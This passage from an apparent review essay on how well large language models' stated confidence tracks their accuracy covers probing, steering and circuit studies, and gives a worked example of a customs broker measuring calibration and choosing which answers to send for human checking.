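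Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used both methods on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times, without asking about its confidence, and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers from the activations just before the model began to answer. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's direction correlated with accuracy at 0.80 after they grouped questions into bands. Grouping usually makes a correlation look stronger because it removes scatter, but the probe still explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on test questions.

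A second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated, and its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.04 with the first probe's direction. That low similarity is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In a stronger test, the ten directions that best predicted accuracy were removed from the activations, and the probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. The model's stated confidence therefore seems to depend mostly on something other than the information that best predicts its success.

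On mathematics problems, steering could raise Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence from 45% to 86% or lower it to 18%. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set the steering strength for each question. This reduced ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral, from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen and from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama.

They conclude that poor calibration is a "readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". The steering experiment supports this less than it seems to. It shows that researchers can make a model state roughly whatever number they choose, and here they used the probe's estimate. A program that printed that estimate next to the answer would serve the user just as well. The evidence that the model has the relevant information comes from the probe, so the conclusion depends on what a probe can show.

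### Solving and rating in the same prompt

Miao and Ungar also found that the relation between confidence and accuracy depends on the task in the prompt. When a model only had to rate its chance of solving a problem, the direction for high stated confidence was weakly aligned with the direction for high accuracy, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When the model also had to solve the problem, the similarity was negative at every layer and reached −0.63. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model may treat signs of effort as signs of engagement, which would raise its confidence on the problems that are hardest for it.

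The name is misleading, because the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The prompt also asked for the rating before the solution. The instruction to solve the problem, rather than any written reasoning, therefore reversed the relation. The result doesn't conflict with Yoon and colleagues' finding that written reasoning can improve stated confidence.

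The result suggests asking for confidence in a separate prompt, which is easy to try. But the opposed directions show only that something inside the network changed. Comparing how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones under each prompt would give better evidence for that advice.

### Whether stated confidence is a readout of token probability

Kumaran and colleagues found evidence that Gemma 3 27B starts assessing its confidence before anyone asks for it, and that the confidence it states isn't simply the probability of its answer converted into a number.

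They tested when the model forms its confidence by steering its activations at the line break between its answer and the request for a confidence rating. A language model processes text in order, so at the line break it has no access to the request that follows. Steering there still changed the rating considerably, which would not be expected if the model formed its confidence only when asked. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the end of the prompt, just before the rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35.

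The researchers then blocked the end of the prompt from drawing directly on the question and answer. This affected the rating no more than a control did. With a short prompt, blocking access to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, roughly twice as many as the control. The model seems to evaluate its answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result and retrieve it when it has to give a number. In this respect stated confidence resembles a human intuition, which also comes with an unprompted feeling of certainty.

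To test the second part of the theory, the researchers combined six measures based on the token probabilities of the answer. Together these explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering at the position that produces the answer's first token had no effect on the rating. Experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and on Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, gave broadly similar results.

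So stated confidence contains information that token probability doesn't. The low correlation that Zhang and colleagues found is probably due partly to this extra information, and not only to information being lost. But the extra information doesn't make stated confidence more accurate. In Gemma, the average token probability of an answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. Much of what influences stated confidence must therefore have little to do with whether the answer is right.

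### Circuits that inflate confidence

A bias towards high numbers may contribute to the gap between a model's internal signals and its stated confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that produce this bias. They had a Qwen and a Llama model, each with about 3 billion parameters, answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99.

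For each wrong answer, the researchers made a copy of the conversation with the right answer in its place. They then measured how strongly the model preferred high ratings to low ones in each version. In some cases this preference was much weaker with the right answer, so the model had been more confident in its mistake than in the truth. The researchers used these cases to trace which connections carried the extra confidence.

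The connections formed a compact circuit, mostly in the middle and later layers. In the Qwen model, about 3,000 of 527,743 connections were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect. Removing them eliminated about three-quarters of the model's bias toward high ratings. Most of the important components were the same across question sets, which suggests that the bias is general rather than specific to one subject.

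Changing these components greatly improved calibration. On questions about people, places and works of varying fame, the Llama model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.570.

| Llama 3.2 3B | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Moderate steering | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Replacing the components' activations with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

The last row has the lowest ECE but a worse Brier score than the row above it. Accuracy was the same in every row because the model had already given its answers, so by Murphy's formula the worse Brier score is probably due to lower resolution. Overwriting the components seems to have lowered average confidence to the right level but also removed some of the differences in confidence between answers.

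A check on a model with 7 billion parameters also found a compact circuit, and steering it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.647 to 0.068 on the same questions. Much larger models may not work the same way. The tracing also started from a selected group of errors, so the circuit may not be the only source of overconfidence.

### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

Stated confidence may also reflect whether the model would stand by its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with eight models. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told what would follow. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know".

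Stated confidence predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC that was 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of models, questions and prompts. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two.

That gap doesn't prove much by itself, because it could appear even if a model's stated confidence were a genuine but imperfect estimate of the truth. If the model withdrew every answer below 70%, for example, its confidence would predict its withdrawals perfectly but its errors only imperfectly. Kumaran therefore examined the part of stated confidence that token probabilities couldn't account for. In four models that answered without reasoning, this part still predicted the later choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

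This test relies on the assumption that token probabilities capture most of the available evidence about correctness. That is reasonable for these four models, whose token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80. It is harder to justify for reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long chain of thought. In four of seven comparisons using reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did.

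On this evidence, "95% sure" often means that the model will give the same answer if asked again. That is useful, but a user normally wants to know how likely the answer is to be correct.

### Whether the model knows but does not say

A probe that finds errors the model didn't flag does not by itself show that the model knew about them. The probe learns from labelled examples, so the researcher supplies feedback that the model's stated confidence never received. Suppose someone recorded radiologists' pulses as they read X-rays, later learned which readings were wrong, and found that a faster pulse predicted mistakes. The information was in the radiologists' bodies, but it would be odd to say that they had known which readings were wrong.

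Defenders of the stronger claim can answer that the signal doesn't come from the probe itself. A simple probe only adds up numbers the network has already computed, and a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels does no better than chance on new questions. This is a good reply to the objection that the signal is an artefact, but it doesn't establish what the signal represents.

The internal signal may partly reflect the question's wording, since some topics and phrasings are more common in hard questions. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers to a question would disagree. On factual questions, the probes usually beat chance within the first few layers. But a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at that early layer in 9 of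 11 cases, so the probes' early success may not show that the model already represents whether it knows the answer.

Later layers carried more information. At its best layer, the probe beat the word-based classifier in all 11 cases, for example by 0.925 to 0.791 for the 7-billion-parameter base model on questions about well-known subjects. Choosing the best layer afterwards favours the probe somewhat, but is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the network evidently contains information that the words alone do not. However, these probes predicted disagreement between a model's answers, which would not reveal a mistake the model repeats every time.

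Models also differ in how much hidden information they have about correctness. Gemma 4 31B has much less than the small Gemma 3 model seemed to have. Kumaran trained one probe on Gemma 4's activations to predict whether its answer was right and another to predict whether it would later keep that answer. The first reached an AUROC of about 0.66, no better than the model's stated confidence and token probabilities combined. The second reached about 0.94, well above what those two signals could achieve together, so the hidden information in this case was mostly about whether the model would keep its answer.

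Internal signals can also be less well calibrated than stated confidence. On mathematics problems, the token probability of the answer had an ECE of at least 0.68 in all three models Miao and Ungar tested, while stated confidence had an ECE between 0.15 and 0.36. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating token probabilities as the truth about a model's uncertainty. When the two measures disagree, only comparing them with correct answers can show which to believe.

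Probes also may not work in new subjects, as Kadavath and colleagues found when they moved from trivia to mathematics and code. Miao and Ungar's steering did work across subjects, since a direction taken from mathematics problems also raised and lowered stated confidence on trivia. But that result concerns changing the confidence a model states, and it doesn't show that a probe for accuracy trained on mathematics can identify wrong trivia answers.

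The best argument that a model uses its internal confidence, and doesn't just carry passive traces of its errors, is that changing this confidence changes its behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested Gemma 3 27B on multiple-choice questions that it could decline to answer. The model declined 66.5% of the questions when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. Steering worked mostly by shifting probability between the real answers and the option to decline.

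Training can also teach a model to include some of this internal information in its stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes two attempts with Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the confidence it was trained to state. The first attempt, which was preregistered, used only questions where the model's most common answer was right. Nearly all of these had high confidence targets, so the model learned to state high confidence on every question, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

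The second attempt kept all the questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774 on new ones. The model's stated confidence was now almost always either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% confidence and 77% of the time at 95%. A control trained the same way but with shuffled confidence values stayed at an AUROC of 0.501. But accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, and the second attempt was not part of the original plan and needs repeating.

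This experiment supports a more modest version of the claim: the small model could learn to say when it was likely to be wrong, rather than already knowing and not saying so. It had information about its likely errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect, and a few thousand examples taught it to use much of that information. But the examples came with an answer key, and the model's stated confidence was useful only after it had learned from them.

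### How this compares with human experts

Kahneman and Klein claim that people can notice nothing in their own minds that distinguishes a sound intuition from a wrong one. A probe that predicts a model's errors doesn't contradict this, because it lets an outsider detect a signal that the model may be unable to report. Evidence from models shows that a system can contain signs of its own mistakes, act on some of them and still state a confidence that hardly reflects them.

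People may also have information about their own errors that they don't report. The neonatal nurses acted on cues they couldn't at first describe, but those cues were in the infants, where others could look for them. Nobody can read an expert's brain in enough detail to run the equivalent of Miao and Ungar's experiments, so we don't know how much of this unreported information experts have.

Models have an advantage over human experts because researchers can look for such information directly and train a probe in an afternoon. But the probe depends on the same two conditions as a human expert, a stable relation (here between the activations and the errors) and clear feedback on enough cases. A hospital with thousands of confirmed diagnoses could train a useful probe on an open model. For long-range forecasts, or for myths that the answer key repeats, the feedback for training a probe would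 be no better than the feedback the model had.

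## How to check a model's confidence in a given domain

How useful a model's confidence is depends on the model, the subject and the wording of the question, so users need to measure it on their own kind of work. They can do this without seeing inside the model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the standard measures require only a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether it was right.

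Suppose a customs broker gives a model short product descriptions and asks for each product's tariff code, along with a confidence from 0 to 100. The broker hopes to file the codes with the highest confidence without checking them.

### Choosing the question and the cases

The broker should first settle the wording of the prompt, because a different format can change the stated confidence. Plain wording is a reasonable start. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of getting confidence from three reasoning models, including instructions to verify the reasoning or to look for signs of doubt in it. A plain request for an answer and a number came within 0.02 of the best AUROC in mathematics, science and the humanities.

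The test cases should be a random sample of the products the broker handles. Models tend to be most overconfident on hard cases, so a sample of unusually hard ones would make the model look worse than it is in daily use. Each case also needs a known answer that the model has not seen. Its training text may include published customs rulings, so it is safer to use rulings issued after its training ended or the firm's own unpublished files.

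Errors in the answer key can make a model look overconfident by marking its right answers wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, automatic scoring marked 86 of one model's 100 trivia answers right and 88 of another's. The researchers then checked every apparent error by hand and dropped one disputed question, which raised the scores to 90 and 91 out of 99. One entry in the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was correct. The broker should also recheck some of the answers marked right, since the key can contain errors in the model's favour too.

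### Reading the results

A check should start with whether the model's confidence varies between answers, since models often give nearly every answer the same high number. When they do, no threshold can separate good answers from bad ones, and the next step is to try another scale or measure.

Suppose that the model's confidence does vary, and that 200 cases give these results:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
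|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 95% | 80 | 68 | 85% | 76% to 91% |
| About 85% | 70 | 49 | 70% | 58% to 79% |
| About 70% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 37% to 63% |
| All | 200 | 142 | 71% | 64% to 77% |

Discrimination comes next. Accuracy falls with stated confidence, and the AUROC is 0.68, so the numbers carry some information about which answers are right.

Calibration is poor, with an ECE of 0.14. The last column gives the range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with each result. If p is the share of right answers among n cases, a standard formula for this range is:

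(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

For the top band, p is 0.85 and n is 80, which gives a range of 76% to 91%. The stated 95% is above that range, so it is too high. The band may still be useful, because its answers were right 85% of the time, compared with 71% overall. The broker can read "95%" as "about 85%", or use Platt scaling to correct all the stated confidences at once.

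Much smaller tests are often inconclusive. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared several kinds of confidence on 50 hard science questions. The correlation between stated confidence and correctness was 0.21, but its 95% interval was wide, from −0.10 to 0.49, partly because only 39 of the replies contained a readable number.

Rare errors take many more cases to detect. Suppose the model gives 60 answers at 99% confidence and all 60 are right. That result rules out only error rates above about 5%, because a model with a 5% error rate would still get all 60 right 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). As a rule of thumb, n cases without an error rule out error rates above 3/n, so it takes about 300 such cases to support a claim of 99% accuracy and about 3,000 to support 99.9%.

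### Accepting some answers and checking the rest

The broker can accept answers above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person, a practice called selective answering or selective prediction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk as its average loss on those cases, which here is the error rate. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

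| Accept answers at | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any confidence | 100% | 29% |
| About 85% or more | 75% | 22% |
| About 95% | 40% | 15% |

No threshold here would satisfy a broker who can tolerate only 5% errors. For other brokers, assuming checks always catch mistakes, a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of the check. If a wrong code costs five times as much as a check, it is worth checking the middle band (0.30 × 5 = 1.5) and the bottom one, but not the top one (0.15 × 5 = 0.75). If a wrong code costs ten times as much, the top band is worth checking too. These calculations use each band's measured error rate, not the model's stated confidence.

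Selective answering works much better when a model's errors are concentrated among its low-confidence answers. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) ranked a model's answers to 1,218 prompts by the probability it gave its top choice. The error rate was 7.3% overall but 2.6% among the most confident 80%, so the other 20% contained 64 of the 89 errors. The most confident 35% (427 answers) contained no errors, though by the rule of three the true error rate could still be up to about 0.7%.

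The result also depends on who handles the cases the model passes on. The same study sent them to a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, which was less accurate on this task. Passing on the least confident 10% raised overall accuracy from 92.7% to 93.4%, but passing on half lowered it to 87.7%. *READY or Not* (2026), which concerns AI agents in businesses, therefore assesses the whole arrangement, including the human reviewers and their cost. A tired or hurried reviewer could lower accuracy just as the larger model did.

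A threshold may look best on one set of cases partly by luck, so the broker should choose it using some of the cases and test it on the rest.

### When to repeat the check

A new check is needed whenever the model, prompt or kind of case changes. ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 0.141 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.069 for its successor, Opus 4.6, although their accuracy was almost the same (74.5% and 76.0%). A correction fitted to the older model could easily be wrong for the newer one.

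A single model's confidence can also be more reliable for some kinds of case than others. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on the same tasks in many languages. On short requests like those made to a voice assistant, a user could accept 80% of the model's answers in English while keeping errors to 5%, but an average of only 66% across languages. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, no confidence threshold kept errors to 10% in 13 of 15 languages. A broker who sets a threshold on English descriptions should check it separately on Turkish ones.

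A person should regularly check a random sample of the accepted answers, even if nothing seems to change. Otherwise the broker will learn the outcome only for the low-confidence cases.

### Asking for confidence or sampling several answers

The broker could measure how often the model's repeated answers agree instead of asking it for a confidence score. Ten answers cost about ten times as much as one. The extra cost may be trivial when the answer is a tariff code of a few digits, but a reasoning model generates another long chain of thought for each answer.

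Del and colleagues compared both methods, and a combination of them, on 17 tasks. They combined the methods by averaging two numbers: the share of answers that agreed with the most common one, and the average confidence stated in those answers. If two answers agree and have stated confidences of 90% and 80%, the combined score is the average of 100% and 85%, or 92.5%.

| AUROC | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
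|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight answers | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight answers | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, two answers | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, eight answers | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining stated confidence with agreement over two answers did better than using either method alone over eight. Stated confidence generally did better than agreement, but law was one exception, with an AUROC over eight answers of 0.594 for stated confidence and 0.668 for agreement. These were reasoning models, so the figures don't measure intuitive confidence and may not apply to immediate answers.

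In other tests, agreement did better than stated confidence for small Qwen models but worse for newer models on a small set of trivia questions. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 24 methods that need only a model's text. They found that no method was best in every condition, though combinations of methods did well in most. The broker can therefore collect two or more answers to each test case, calculate all three measures and keep the one that works best.

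Agreement among a model's repeated answers needs checking against known answers, just as its stated confidence does. Ding analysed results from 53 people who each sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On graduate-level science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong.

A large enough record of past cases can replace most of the sampling. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds 50 similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates the share it got right. The program also shows the model some of this record, asks it to restate its confidence, and averages the restated confidence with that share. The method's AUROC matched or beat that of agreement among ten answers in 23 of 24 comparisons,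 with a tenth of the computation for generating answers. On agent tasks, setting aside the 10% with the lowest confidence raised the success rate by up to 8.7 percentage points.

The comparison with agreement is somewhat uneven, because the program learns from graded tasks and agreement doesn't need any. The method also needs a long record; the benchmarks contained roughly 500 to 12,000 tasks each. With only 200 cases, the 50 nearest would be a quarter of the record and many would not be very similar to the new case, so the broker's table of bands is a sensible substitute.

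### When no answers are known in time

Some users can't collect known answers before they have to decide. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) notes that physicians often never learn how their diagnoses turned out, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see the results of an investment.

The conditions for expert intuition can help users decide where to be careful, for example with calculations, obscure facts and rules that changed recently.

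Judging a domain by the conditions gives much weaker evidence than a measurement. In the comparison of 33 models, regularity was a poor guide to where stated confidence was informative, and a user can rarely tell how often or how accurately the training text covered a topic. A user also needs an error rate to set a threshold, and the conditions don't provide one.

A user can often partly check a model's confidence by testing it on older cases that were resolved after its training ended, or by having experts independently judge a random sample. Testing it on questions that resolve sooner can also help, although skill on these may not carry over to slower ones, as the St. Louis weather forecasters showed. Disagreement among repeated answers is another warning sign. Until better evidence arrives, it is safest to ignore the model's stated confidence when a mistake would be serious, and to record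 each answer and its confidence so that they can be checked properly later.

### How people read a model's confidence

A model's informative confidence is useful only if readers interpret it well. Steyvers and colleagues compared confidence calculated from models' token probabilities with the judgments of people who saw only the models' explanations. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' AUROCs were between 0.59 and 0.60. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

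Both gaps narrowed when the wording of an explanation matched the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" accompanied the doubtful answers. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so even when they recognised a doubtful answer, they could seldom find a better one. Selective answering has the same weakness if the reviewer doesn't know the field.

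A model's certainty can also make people more confident in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it wasn't, and whether the AI was right made less difference to their ratings.

More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. Showing a separate score for each reasoning step made them less sure of their own answers, but also less likely to check the facts elsewhere. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

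People can learn to correct a model's confidence if they get good feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to use a simulated AI's stated confidence to judge whether its answer was right. They told participants the result after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant a probable error, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

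Those conditions were unusually good for learning, because feedback was immediate and an ideal judge could have identified the AI's errors from its confidence with 97% accuracy. Most real models' confidence is a much less accurate guide to their errors. A broker who hears about a wrong tariff code months later, if at all, is unlikely to learn the same correction from experience alone and will do better with a written record.

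Withholding doubtful answers also affects whether people accept the rest. Wolczynski and colleagues had people make personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised every time or held back at random times. Its advice was always sound. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes held back, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgment. Those who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less of it.
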